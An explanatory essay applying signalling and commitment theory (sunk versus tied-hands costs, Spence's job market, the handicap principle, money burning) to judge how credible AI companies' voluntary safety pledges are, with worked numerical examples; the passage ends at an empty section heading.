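# Costly Signals and Binding Commitments in Corporate Safety Pledges

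## Two ways a cost can make a safety pledge believable

A safety pledge is a company's public promise to do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. A carmaker may promise to recall any vehicle with a certain fault. An AI developer may promise to test its systems for dangerous abilities before selling them, or to hold back any system that fails. Customers, employees, investors and regulators have to decide how much to rely on such a promise before they can see whether the company keeps it.

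Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in job markets, insurance and international crises, and much of their work concerns cost. A company can give outsiders evidence of its sincerity by paying for something that an insincere company would not pay for. It can also arrange to lose something if it breaks its promise, which gives it a reason to keep the promise whatever its intentions are. The difference matters because the promise is tested later than it is made. Money spent today is evidence about the people who run the company today, but by the time the promise becomes expensive to keep, those people may have left or may face much stronger competitors.

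### Why outsiders discount a bare promise

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what the models can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on the security of model weights.

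A company could score low in that exercise without breaking its word, because the scores depended on published evidence and only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. But this means outsiders cannot tell a company that quietly complied from one that signed and did nothing, which is much of the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for noncompliance and often lack monitoring. The wording was often vague too. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly violate that.

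Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and nothing to break. To see why a sensible listener discounts it, suppose there are two types of firm, which differ in a lasting trait that outsiders cannot see. A careful firm values keeping its safety promises for their own sake, while an opportunistic firm does not. Both like being trusted, so both will make a promise if it is free. An observer who thought a firm had an even chance of being careful should still think so after hearing the promise, because either type would have made it.

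*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a promise to do something, or refrain from doing it, in the future. A commitment is credible if the audience expects the pledger to keep it. The paper is about how the United States might reassure rival states about its future use of powerful AI, but the definition applies equally well to companies. Game theorists add the stricter condition that the audience should believe the pledge because keeping it will be rational when the time comes, not merely because it looks attractive when the pledge is announced.

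Patell and Guest distinguish two ways to make a pledge believable. The pledger can convey information about what it wants, or it can change its own later choice so that it has no incentive, or no ability, to break its word. Information is enough if the audience's only problem is not knowing what the pledger wants. If the pledger would gain by breaking the promise, more information just confirms the audience's fears, and only a change in the pledger's incentives will help.

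A costly signal is an action whose cost leads observers to revise their beliefs about a firm's type. A binding commitment is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise costlier, or impossible, whatever the firm's type. Many writers use "costly signal" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

The standard version of the distinction comes from the study of international crises, where a government may need to convince a rival that it would fight. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a leader to do this. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands, usually by taking a public stand that voters at home would punish the leader for abandoning. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

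In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) starts from Fearon's wording, in which sunk-cost signals are costly to send but "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge". A hand-tying action makes backing down more costly if the challenge comes, and costs nothing if it never does.

Quek traces the idea to a 1976 economics article by Michael Spence. It contrasts contingent contracts, whose terms depend on what the buyer later observes about the product, with signals that the seller pays for regardless of how the buyer responds. A contingent contract such as a warranty works only if someone other than the seller can see the defect. Similarly, a penalty for releasing an unsafe model does nothing if only the developer knows that the model failed its test.

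Fearon's leader threatens to act, so tying hands means ensuring that the leader would lose something by backing down. A company that makes a safety pledge usually promises to hold back, so it has to stand to lose something by going ahead. Patell and Guest make the same reversal for states that want to show restraint.

In the equilibria of Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. Tying hands has a similar appeal for a company, because a penalty for breach costs an honest firm nothing, while money sunk in a signal is gone however well the firm behaves afterwards. It also has a similar drawback, because the firm remains bound by its promise even if making it turns out to have been a mistake.

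### Four kinds of cost

Quek noticed that sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ both in timing and in whether they depend on what the sender does next. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterward, but bears a tied-hands cost later and only if it fails to follow through. If these two features can vary separately, there should be four kinds of cost, and Quek named the other two. The table applies his scheme to a company that makes a safety pledge.

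| | The firm bears it whether or not it keeps the promise | It depends on whether the firm keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: a specialised testing laboratory | Reducible cost: a deposit that the firm gets back by keeping its word |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost: outside audits every year for a fixed term | Tied-hands cost: a penalty, or lost custom, after a breach |

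Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their examples cover governments as well as companies, and some fit Quek's definitions better than others.

CSET's example of a sunk cost is a large investment in facilities for testing and evaluating AI. The developer cannot get the money back, whether it later heeds the test results or ignores them. Few real expenses are purely sunk, though. A testing laboratory also makes later tests cheaper, which benefits the developer only if it keeps testing. Quek calls these mixed cases and recommends splitting them into components, since each component affects belief in a different way.

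Instalment costs are fixed costs that the sender will bear in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. CSET's AI examples are continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. A company could also sign up for yearly inspections by an outside auditor, but it might later stop paying for them. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender cannot escape, or could escape only at greater expense, from those it could simply abandon. He notes that the second kind may need the support of a tied-hands arrangement, such as a heavy cancellation fee. Without such an arrangement, the audits may even give the company a reason to break its promise, since it could dismiss the auditor the same day and save the auditor's fee.

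A reducible cost is one the sender pays up front but can offset later by doing what it said it would do. In Quek's example, a state that builds bomb shelters has already paid for something that makes a war less damaging to it, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. CSET proposes investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can examine. This example fits loosely, because although the research may well pay for itself in time, a firm that broke its promise and released a dangerous model would still own the research. Patell and Guest's example of escrow fits better. A third party holds assets that the pledger recovers by honouring the commitment and forfeits by violating it. They regard escrow between states as speculative, but a company could set it up with cash and a bank. Reducible costs may also be the kind that audiences grasp most readily, since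 in Quek's survey experiments only they made a threat more believable even when the sum was small.

The other way is to tie the company's hands. CSET's example is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. The White House pledges were such commitments, and they came with no penalties, so publishing a promise does not by itself tie a company's hands. A promise does so to the extent that someone would notice a breach and the company would lose customers or staff or face hostile regulators as a result. Otherwise it is cheap talk. Patell and Guest doubt that these audience costs alone could restrain a state with an enormous amount to gain, and the same doubt applies to companies with a great deal of revenue at stake. A firm can depend less on how its audience reacts by giving someone else a contractual claim on a specific sum or asset, which the economist Oliver Williamson called a hostage.

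The columns of the table matter more than the rows for predicting what a firm will do later. Only the two costs in the right-hand column change the firm's later choice. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That definition describes only the right-hand column, since the firm that built a laboratory has paid for it whether or not it backs down.

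### A developer whose model fails its test

A numerical example shows the difference. A developer promises not to release any model that fails a certain safety test. The developer may be a careful firm, which values keeping its word at $200 million, or an opportunistic one, which places no value on it. Being trusted to keep the promise is worth $100 million a year to either type, say because cautious customers will then buy from it. Some time later, a model fails the test. Releasing it anyway would bring the firm $150 million, and this gain is the temptation to break the promise.

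If there are no other costs, the careful firm keeps the promise, because keeping it is worth 200 to the firm and breaking it is worth 150. The opportunistic firm breaks it, because keeping it is worth 0 and breaking it is worth 150. The money a firm has already earned from being trusted doesn't affect the choice, since the firm has that money either way.

Now suppose the firm spent 60 on safety when it made the promise and cannot recover any of it. Or suppose it signed an agreement to forfeit 300 if it releases a failed model. The table shows each firm's position when it decides whether to release a failed model.

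| Firm | Cost | If it keeps the promise | If it breaks the promise | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | None | 0 | 150 | Breaks, for a gain of 150 |
| Opportunistic | 60 already spent | −60 | 90 | Breaks, for a gain of 150 |
| Opportunistic | 300 forfeited on breach | 0 | −150 | Keeps, for a gain of 150 |
| Careful | None | 200 | 150 | Keeps, for a gain of 50 |
| Careful | 60 already spent | 140 | 90 | Keeps, for a gain of 50 |
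| Careful | 300 forfeited on breach | 200 | −150 | Keeps, for a gain of 350 |

The 60 leaves each firm poorer and changes neither firm's decision. A little algebra shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Write *v* for the value that the firm puts on keeping its word, *T* for the temptation, *S* for the sum already spent and *F* for the sum forfeited on breach. Keeping the promise leaves the firm with *v* − *S*, and breaking it leaves the firm with *T* − *S* − *F*. The firm therefore keeps the promise when

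*v* − *S* ≥ *T* − *S* − *F*, which is the same as *F* ≥ *T* − *v*.

*S*, the cost of the laboratory, appears on both sides and cancels, whether it is 60 or 600. *F*, the forfeit, appears on only one side. The opportunistic firm meets the condition only if *F* is at least 150, so a forfeit of 300 is more than enough, but 100 would fail. The careful firm meets the condition with no forfeit.

The firm ends up 300 worse off by breaking the promise than by keeping it, whether it pays the 300 after a breach or places it in escrow beforehand and gets it back by keeping its word. The timing still matters, because a firm might dispute a penalty or be bankrupt when it falls due, while money in escrow is already out of its control. But the firm can't use the money while it is in escrow.

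The same condition covers reputation. If customers stopped trusting the firm after a breach, it would lose 100 for each later year in which they would otherwise have trusted it, and *F* would include those losses. Two such years would outweigh the temptation of 150, provided that outsiders found out about the breach and cared. The table leaves out these losses, so it describes a firm that doesn't expect them.

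Patell and Guest derive the same kind of threshold in their model of states. Tying hands works there only if the cost of reneging is at least as large as the gain from it, and when it does, both the aggressive state and the restrained state hold back. Likewise, once the 300 is at stake, a firm of either type keeps its promise, so an observer learns nothing about the firm's type by watching it do so. The observer can rely on the promise as long as the 300 remains at stake and exceeds the temptation, but has no particular reason to rely on the firm for anything else.

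The 60 can only work the other way, by changing what outsiders believe about the firm before the choice arrives. Whether it does depends on which firms would be willing to spend it. At these prices, a firm of either type would come out 40 ahead if spending 60 bought it even one year of trust.

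## Signalling theory: costs that show what kind of firm is paying

An expense shows which type a firm is only if the careful firm will pay it and the opportunistic firm will not. An expense of 60 does not meet this condition if both types would pay it for a year of trust. The economist Michael Spence worked out when there is an expense that separates the types, using the example of an employer who cannot tell good applicants from bad ones.

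### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined one employer and two groups of applicants. Members of Group I each produce work worth 1 and members of Group II each produce work worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart until some time after hiring. Applicants can get education, which in this example does not affect their productivity. An amount *y* of education costs a member of Group I *y* and a member of Group II *y*/2, including money, time and effort.

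Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y*\*, belongs to Group II and that everyone else belongs to Group I. The employer therefore offers a wage of 2 to the first lot and 1 to the rest. Any education short of *y*\* is wasted, and so is any beyond it, so each applicant buys either none or exactly *y*\*. A member of Group I buys none if

1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* > 1.

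A member of Group II buys *y*\* if

2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. The employer later finds that the educated recruits are more productive and has no reason to change the wages, so the next round of applicants makes the same choices. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types act differently. The employer can therefore infer applicants' productivity from their education, even though the education teaches them nothing.

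The same market can also settle into a pooling outcome, in which both types act alike and the action doesn't distinguish them. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group. The employer assumes that anyone without the required education belongs to Group I, and that anyone with it is an average applicant, worth 1.5. If the requirement is below 0.5, everyone meets it, because the education costs less than the extra 0.5 it brings in wages. The employer then hires the average mix it expected. Every applicant has paid for a qualification that gives the employer no information, but any one of them would be worse off without it.

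Spence notes that this empty requirement could survive even if education cost both groups the same, but the separating outcome could not. His "critical assumption" is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality the employer wants. This assumption is necessary for separation but not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not cost enough to keep Group I out, and three would cost too much for Group II.

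Spence's model describes job seekers who look for work too rarely to have a reputation for honesty to protect. AI developers are few and face the same customers and regulators year after year, so reputation can provide some of the credibility that cost provides in his model. But an employer who hires every year soon learns whether graduates are better workers. People watching AI companies see few safety pledges put to a serious test, so they could be wrong for a long time about what safety spending shows about a company.

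### Buying a year of trust

The same reasoning applies to the developer that promises not to release a model that fails its safety test. Take a single year in which a model does fail, and again count in millions of dollars. Trust is worth 100 to the careful firm, which will hold the model back. The opportunistic firm plans to release it for a further 150, and suppose it can do so only while customers trust it. Trust is then worth 250 to the opportunistic firm. (The 200 that the careful firm gets from keeping its word doesn't enter into this, since it gets that whether or not anyone believes it.)

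Either firm can set up a safety programme, and outsiders can see how large it is. Each unit of the programme, a fixed amount of testing and repair, costs the careful firm 0.3 and the opportunistic firm 1.2. These costs are assumptions, and much depends on them. Suppose customers trust only firms whose programme reaches a certain size.

| Size customers require | Careful firm pays | Careful firm's net gain | Opportunistic firm pays | Opportunistic firm's net gain | Who sets up the programme |
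|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 units | 45 | 55 | 180 | 70 | Both |
| 210 units | 63 | 37 | 252 | −2 | Careful firm only |
| 300 units | 90 | 10 | 360 | −110 | Careful firm only |
| 400 units | 120 | −20 | 480 | −230 | Neither |

The opportunistic firm will fund a programme of up to 250 ÷ 1.2, or about 208 units, and the careful firm will fund up to 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333. Any requirement between these two sizes separates the types, because only the careful firm will meet it. The smallest such programme costs the careful firm 62.5 and leaves it 37.5 better off than if nobody trusted it. Larger programmes in the range cost it more and give customers no more information.

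That 62.5 is almost the same sum as the 60 that customers could learn nothing from, but the other firm would now have to pay 250 to look the same, instead of 60. Customers therefore have to see the programme itself, not just the amount spent. An opportunistic firm that spent 62.5 would get only 52 units for its money, but a press release announcing "$62.5 million for safety" would read the same from either firm. If customers could see only the amount spent, the opportunistic firm would be willing to spend up to 250 to win their trust, and the careful firm only 100.

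The careful firm's cost advantage also has to be large enough. In Spence's market both groups gain the same amount from the higher wage, so any difference in cost allows a requirement that separates them. Here the opportunistic firm gains two and a half times as much from trust as the careful firm, so its cost per unit has to be more than two and a half times as high. If a unit cost the opportunistic firm 0.6 instead of 1.2, it would pay for up to 417 units, more than the careful firm would.

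For the same reason, signalling gets harder as the stakes rise. With the original costs, if releasing the failed model were worth more than 300 instead of 150, the opportunistic firm would match any programme that the careful firm could justify. Signalling also gets harder when demand for trustworthiness is weak. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut. If cheaper rivals cut the ordinary value of a year's trust from 100 to 40 for both types, the careful firm would pay for at most 133 units and the opportunistic firm for up to 158, so no programme could distinguish them.

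### Why safety work might cost a careful firm less

The most plausible reason is that a careful firm wants what the programme produces. Signatories of the White House commitments promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. A company that intends to fix its faults can use the reports it pays for, while one that intends to ship regardless is left with a list of known faults and perhaps a record that will embarrass it later. Similarly, a firm that would have held a model back anyway loses little by adopting a test that can block its release.

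Staff may also make costs differ between firms. Spence counted psychic costs along with money. A careful firm may find it easier to hire and keep people who care about safety, while an opportunistic one has to pay them more or put up with their objections.

But much of a safety programme lacks this property. The same commitments include a programme to detect insider threats, with protections to match those for "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", in the wording that Wang and colleagues turned into scoring criteria. Any company with secrets worth stealing has a commercial reason to do that, so while it may be excellent safety work, it is little evidence of whether the company would hold back a profitable model. The commitments also include joining an industry forum on safety standards, which is probably easy for any company.

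A signal can also be mistaken for evidence of the wrong trait. Spence observed that a signal's cost can correlate with one ability and not another, so the same qualification is informative for some jobs and useless for others. A large developer with plenty of computing power and experienced engineers might pay 0.3 for each unit of testing whatever its intentions, while a small developer that meant its promise paid 1.2. A large testing programme would then be evidence of the firm's size rather than its sincerity.

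If both types paid 0.3 a unit, the careful firm would still pay for at most 333 units, but the opportunistic firm would pay for up to 833, so no requirement could pick out the careful firm. A programme of 500 units would be a bad sign, since only a firm that planned to break its promise could hope to recover the cost. Spending that costs both types the same can work as a signal only where the careful firm has more to gain from trust, and this one-year example assumes the reverse.

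### The handicap principle

Biologists have argued over the same problem for fifty years, and their argument bears on the common intuition that a company must be sincere about a pledge if it makes a real sacrifice.

Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, asked why peahens should prefer males with enormous tails, which attract predators and make escape harder. He suggested that the tail is useful to the peahen because it is a burden. A weaker male would not have survived with one, so the tail is hard to fake. This became known as the handicap principle. In later work Zahavi emphasised waste, arguing that an animal that squanders energy proves it has energy to spare.

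Early mathematical models did not support the idea. The biologist Richard Dawkins pointed out that, on this logic, evolution ought to favour males with one leg and one eye. Opinion turned after Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, published a model in which honest signalling was stable. Each male has a true quality *q*, which females cannot see, and chooses how much to advertise, *a*. Females use the advertising to form an estimate of his quality, *p*. His fitness, *w*, depends on all three. Advertising lowers it, at a rate *w*₁, which is negative, and a better estimate raises it, at a rate *w*₂. Honest signalling requires that

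*w*₁/*w*₂ increases with *q*.

The condition is that a little more advertising must cost a better male less, relative to what he gains from being thought better. The safety programme satisfies the same kind of condition. Each unit costs the careful firm 0.3 against a prize of 100, or 0.3% of the prize, and costs the opportunistic firm 1.2 against a prize of 250, or 0.48%. The careful firm can therefore afford more units before the cost equals its prize.

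Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, dispute Grafen's claim that his model vindicated Zahavi and his conclusion that honest persuasion "necessitates waste". In their reading, the males in the model waste nothing. They invest in advertising until further investment would bring no net benefit, as they would with any other useful trait, and better males invest more because their marginal costs are lower. Penn and Számadó consider the model virtually identical to Spence's. They add that honest males bear a positive cost in it only because Grafen assumed that the worst males bear none, an assumption that is realistic but not necessary for honesty.

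Differences in benefit can keep a signal honest, just as differences in cost can. In models of chicks begging for food, for example, a hungry chick can gain more from a meal than a well-fed one, so the begging may be honest even if it tires both equally.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "handicap". Grafen wrote that advertising could not work if it were equally costly to good and bad males, so the two sides agree that cost alone does not make a signal work. They disagree about whether honest signallers must bear a cost, and on this the later mathematics favours the critics. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived the full set of cost schedules that keep a signal honest in a broad class of models. One part of each schedule sets the cost to an honest signaller. They show that this part can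 take any value, including a negative one, in which case the signaller profits from the signal itself. Honesty depends on the other part, which determines what happens to a signaller who departs from the honest signal.

Számadó, Samu and Takács tested this on 196 students in a Budapest laboratory (*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, 2022). Senders had high or low quality and chose a strong or a weak signal, and receivers decided whether to give them a prize worth 1,200 forints. The experimenters varied whether high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, sent it free or received money for it. Separately, they varied whether switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost low-quality senders more than high-quality ones. This difference in switching costs affected the reliability of the signals far more. Honesty was very high even when high-quality senders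 received 100 forints for the strong signal, provided that low-quality senders had to pay 1,500 for it.

The students had an easier task than anyone judging a company, since they played repeatedly and learned after each round whether they had succeeded. Still, the result agrees with the arithmetic of the safety programme. If the careful firm recouped the full cost of its testing, a programme of 210 units would separate the types just as well, as long as it still cost the opportunistic firm 252.

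The size of an expense does not by itself show whether a company will keep its pledge. An observer also needs to know what the same programme would have cost a company that planned to break its word, and what that company would have gained by being believed. Annual reports contain neither figure. The observer can sometimes make a reasonable guess, for example that a firm planning to release unsafe models would be very reluctant to give independent testers free access to them. But any conclusion then depends mostly on that guess rather than on the size of the budget.

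### Faked signals

So far we have assumed that the opportunistic firm either runs the real programme or has none. In practice it might imitate one. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses signalling theory to study how AI developers show that their work benefits society. One of the things the paper lists to check is "fakeability", meaning how easily a developer can send the signal without doing what it stands for. For example, a company could offer a bug bounty that excludes its most important model. Wang and colleagues' criteria address this by including whether the bounty covers the flagship system.

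A pledge is easiest to fake when the company assesses its own compliance. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, AI laboratories define what safety means in their voluntary commitments, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. A firm that decides what counts as a unit can announce 210 of them almost regardless of what it spends, so the difference between 0.3 and 1.2 disappears.

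A signal can remain informative even if some firms fake it. Grafen compares cheats to a tax on the signal's meaning. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms are careful and all have the programme, while 10 of the 50 opportunistic firms have a cheap imitation. A customer who sees a programme should then estimate an 83% chance (50 in 60) that the firm is careful, rather than 100%. If 40 opportunistic firms could fake it, the chance would fall to 56%, barely above the 50% the customer started with.

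Partial honesty can also arise without any trick. Suppose customers will rely on a firm only if it has at least a 75% chance of being careful, and they look for a programme of 150 units, which costs an opportunistic firm 180. If a third of opportunistic firms set one up, a firm with a programme has exactly a 75% chance of being careful, and customers are indifferent about relying on it. If they rely on it 72% of the time, an opportunistic firm expects to receive 72% of 250, or 180, which equals the programme's cost, so it is indifferent about setting one up. A careful firm expects to receive 72 and spends 45. Nobody can do better by changing course, and the programme remains informative but not conclusive.

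Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, ran computer simulations of a biological signalling game that allowed both hybrid and fully honest, costly signalling, and found that evolution was far more likely to produce the hybrid kind. Companies do not evolve like animals, but the result is a reason to expect safety spending to be partial evidence of what kind of firm is paying more often than it is proof.

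### What observers expect

Every requirement from about 208 to 333 units separates the two types, and the costs don't determine which requirement customers will adopt. Spence found the same in his job market, where any education requirement *y*\* between 1 and 2 separates more able applicants from less able ones. He showed that two groups of equally able applicants, such as men and women, could face different requirements, say 1.1 and 1.9, because employers expected different things of them. The more able members of the second group would then spend more on education to prove the same ability.

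Signalling can even leave both of Spence's groups worse off. If half the applicants are in each group and nobody buys education, the employer pays all of them 1.5. In the separating outcome, Group I gets 1, and Group II gets 2 but spends more than 0.5 on education, which leaves it with less than 1.5. Similarly, if customers were willing to trust a developer that was as likely to be opportunistic as careful, the careful firm would get its 100 without spending anything on a signal. If customers came to expect safety programmes, the firm would have to spend at least 62.5. The customers would gain, though, because they could then avoid the opportunistic firm.

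The meaning of a safety programme therefore depends partly on convention, and in a young industry the convention may not exist yet. A developer that pays 63 for 210 units gains no trust if its customers look for 300. Mistaken expectations can also last, because they may stop firms from producing the evidence that would correct them. Customers who distrust every firm with fewer than 400 units will never see a programme that large, since it would cost the careful firm 120 to win trust worth 100. If the careful firm then sets up no programme, customers will not find out that 210 units would have been enough.

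## Money burning: conspicuous safety spending as a signal

A testing programme can separate careful firms from opportunistic ones if each unit of testing costs careful firms less. Some other spending, such as a full-page newspaper advertisement about safety, costs every firm the same. Economists use the term "money burning" for visible spending whose only function is to show that the firm bore a cost.

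Money burning can still separate the types, but only if the careful firm has more to gain from being believed. If trust is worth *G*ᶜ to the careful firm and *G*ᵒ to the opportunistic one, the sum burned, *b*, has to satisfy

*G*ᵒ ≤ *b* ≤ *G*ᶜ,

so that only the careful firm finds it worth paying.

### Advertising and repeat purchases

Economists first studied this condition in advertising, much of which tells buyers almost nothing. Viewers know that a celebrity who praises a soft drink was paid to do so. Nelson (1974) argued in *Advertising as Information* that the useful information in such an advertisement is simply that the brand advertises.

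His argument concerns what he called experience qualities, which a buyer discovers only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. (A buyer can check the style of a dress in the shop.) The buyer's main power over the seller of tuna is to refuse to buy it again. In Nelson's notation, slightly simplified, the seller's profit is

(*P* − *C*) × *I* × (1 + *r*) − *A*,

where *P* is the price, *C* the average cost of production, *I* the number of first-time sales, *r* the chance that a first-time buyer comes back, and *A* the spending on advertising. If the seller makes $1 on each can, a new customer is worth $1.90 to a brand that 90% of buyers buy again and $1.10 to a brand that 10% buy again. If it takes $1.50 of advertising to attract a new customer, only the better brand can afford it.

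Nelson had other reasons for thinking that heavily advertised brands are better buys. One was that efficient producers want to sell more, so they both advertise more and offer better value. He also admitted that if the size of the advertising budget impresses buyers, the biggest advertisers should boast about their budgets, and they don't. He attributed this to advertising's bad reputation.

Milgrom and Roberts (1984), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, formalised the idea in a signalling model of a new product. The firm can signal quality with its introductory price, with advertising that contains no direct information, or with both. The model depends on repeat purchases. As Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) summarise it in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product Quality*, good producers get more repeat sales, so they earn more in the long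 run from advertising that brings in first-time buyers.

Repeat sales may not be enough to make advertising a credible signal if the bad product is cheaper to make, because the bad firm then earns more from each customer it fools. Kihlstrom and Riordan examined this problem with two models in *Advertising as a Signal* (1984). In the first, good firms eventually earn a good name whether or not they advertise, and advertising can signal quality only if quality raises a firm's fixed costs but not the cost of each extra unit. In the second, a firm that doesn't advertise never earns a good name, and advertising may work even if the bad product is somewhat cheaper to make. An opportunistic AI developer is like the bad firm with low costs, since it collects an extra 150 by abusing the trust it wins.

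These models show how advertising could signal quality, but not whether it usually does. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, surveyed a century of research and concluded that no single view of advertising holds in all settings. Some advertising informs buyers, directly or indirectly, and some may just change their tastes.

### Five years of trust

The one-year example fails this condition, because trust is worth 100 to the careful developer and 250 to the opportunistic one. (All sums are again in millions of dollars.)

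Now suppose that outsiders discover any breach after a year, and that a careful firm keeps their trust for five years. Ignoring interest, trust is now worth 500 to the careful firm. An opportunistic firm that releases a failed model in the first year still gains only 250, because nobody trusts it afterwards. Burning any sum between 250 and 500 therefore distinguishes the careful firm from the opportunistic one. If customers trust only firms that burn 300, the careful firm gains 200 after the burn, while the opportunistic firm would lose 50.

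The result depends heavily on how quickly the breach comes to light.

| When outsiders discover the breach | Opportunistic firm's gain from trust | Careful firm's gain from trust | Sums that separate the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 250 | 500 | 250 to 500 |
| After two years | 350 | 500 | 350 to 500 |
| After three years | 450 | 500 | 450 to 500 |
| After four years | 550 | 500 | None |
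| Not within five years | 650 | 500 | None |

Exposure may also be uncertain. If a breach comes to light either after one year or not at all, the chance of exposure has to be above 37.5% for any amount of spending to work as a signal. Below that, the opportunistic firm expects to gain more than 500.

The careful firm also has to survive long enough to benefit from being trusted. If it has a 40% chance of failing each year after the first, its expected gain from trust drops to about 231, which is less than the opportunistic firm's 250. Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, added the risk of failure to Milgrom and Roberts's model and found two opposing effects on the incentive to advertise. Advertising can rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger, so it would be hard to interpret a change in safety spending when competition increases.

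A more serious difficulty is that the example has the opportunistic firm break its promise in the first year, perhaps because its managers need the money at once. A patient opportunistic firm could make 500 by holding the model back and only 250 by releasing it, so it would hold the model back and be willing to burn as much as the careful firm. If another model failed in the fifth year, with no later trust at stake, it could release that one, raise its total to 650, and outbid the careful firm.

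The advertising models avoid this problem because the quality of the product is already fixed when the firm advertises. A developer can instead choose to keep its promise only as long as doing so is profitable, so the prospect of future sales restrains it whatever its type. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Spending on a brand can then act as a hostage, which the firm loses if it breaks its promises, but the spending would no longer signal the firm's type.

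### When the less trustworthy side gains more

Patell and Guest prove a general version of the one-year result in their model of states. State A may soon have AI powerful enough to dominate State B. A *restrained* State A would gain nothing from dominating State B, while an *aggressive* one would gain *V*. State B can't tell which type it faces and can start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*. State A can try to reassure State B by first paying a sunk cost *m*.

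Suppose that paying *m* prevents the war and not paying brings it on. The restrained state pays if −*m* ≥ −*c*, which means *m* ≤ *c*. The aggressive state pays, waits and then attacks, unless *V* − *m* ≤ −*c*, which means *m* ≥ *V* + *c*. No sum meets both conditions. Both states want to avoid the war, but the aggressive one also gains from attacking later, so it is always willing to pay more. With *c* at 100 and *V* at 150, the limits are 100 and 250, as in the developer's one-year example.

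A partly honest signal fails here too, because the aggressive state values any change that a payment produces in State B's willingness to hold off more than the restrained state does. Any payment that is worthwhile for the restrained state is therefore also worthwhile for the aggressive one, so seeing the payment should never make State B more confident that it faces the restrained state.

The argument also applies to any company that would gain more by abusing trust than by keeping it, but companies are in that position less often. State A chooses at the end of the game, when it may be too powerful for anyone to punish. Most companies still have customers who can leave and regulators who can intervene, so the value of being trusted in later years can restore the careful firm's advantage. That future trust is worth much less to a developer that is close to bankruptcy, or to one whose next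 model would put it so far ahead that customers would have to buy from it anyway.

Patell and Guest allow that sunk costs might help indirectly, because a domestic audience may be angrier with a government that wasted resources on a promise and then broke it than with one that merely broke it. Similarly, a company that made a great show of its safety spending might look worse after a breach. But this would be a tied-hands cost, and it would depend on somebody noticing the breach.

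### Burning money to show what comes next

So far we have treated the money a firm burns as evidence of its type, but in principle it could also be evidence of what the firm plans to do. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) studies this possibility with a small game, which we can retell with two developers, A and B.

Developers A and B must each choose either A's testing standard or B's, without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same standard, the developer whose standard it is gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Before they choose, A may publicly burn 2 units of its own payoff.

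If A burned 2 and then chose B's standard, it would end up with −1 at best. It could have had at least 0 by choosing B's standard without burning anything. So when B sees A burn the money, B concludes that A will choose its own standard, and chooses that standard too. A ends up with 3.

If A burns nothing, B knows that A could have had 3 by burning, and that choosing B's standard would give A at most 1. B should therefore conclude that A intends to choose its own standard in this case too. A then gets its full 5 just by having the option to burn.

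Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. An observer interprets a player's past choice, including a choice not to spend, by asking which future plan would explain it. This requires a lot of confidence that the other player reasons logically. Ben-Porath and Dekel point out that it is also fragile, because usually both players can burn money. If A burns first and B second, B gets its preferred outcome. They conclude that signalling future actions is "at the least, problematic", while the objection doesn't apply to signalling types, because one player's spending doesn't change the other's fixed traits.

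Ben-Porath and Dekel's result is also hard to apply to safety pledges because it requires the spender's favourite outcome to be one that both sides would stick to if they expected it. An opportunistic developer's favourite outcome is for customers to trust it while it breaks its promise, but customers who expected that would not trust it. Forward induction could even count against the developer. In the one-year example, a developer that burned 120 to win trust would lose 20 overall if it held back the failed model, but gain 130 overall if it released the model. An observer who assumed that the developer had a sensible reason for spending the money would therefore expect a breach.

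### Burned money and cheap talk together

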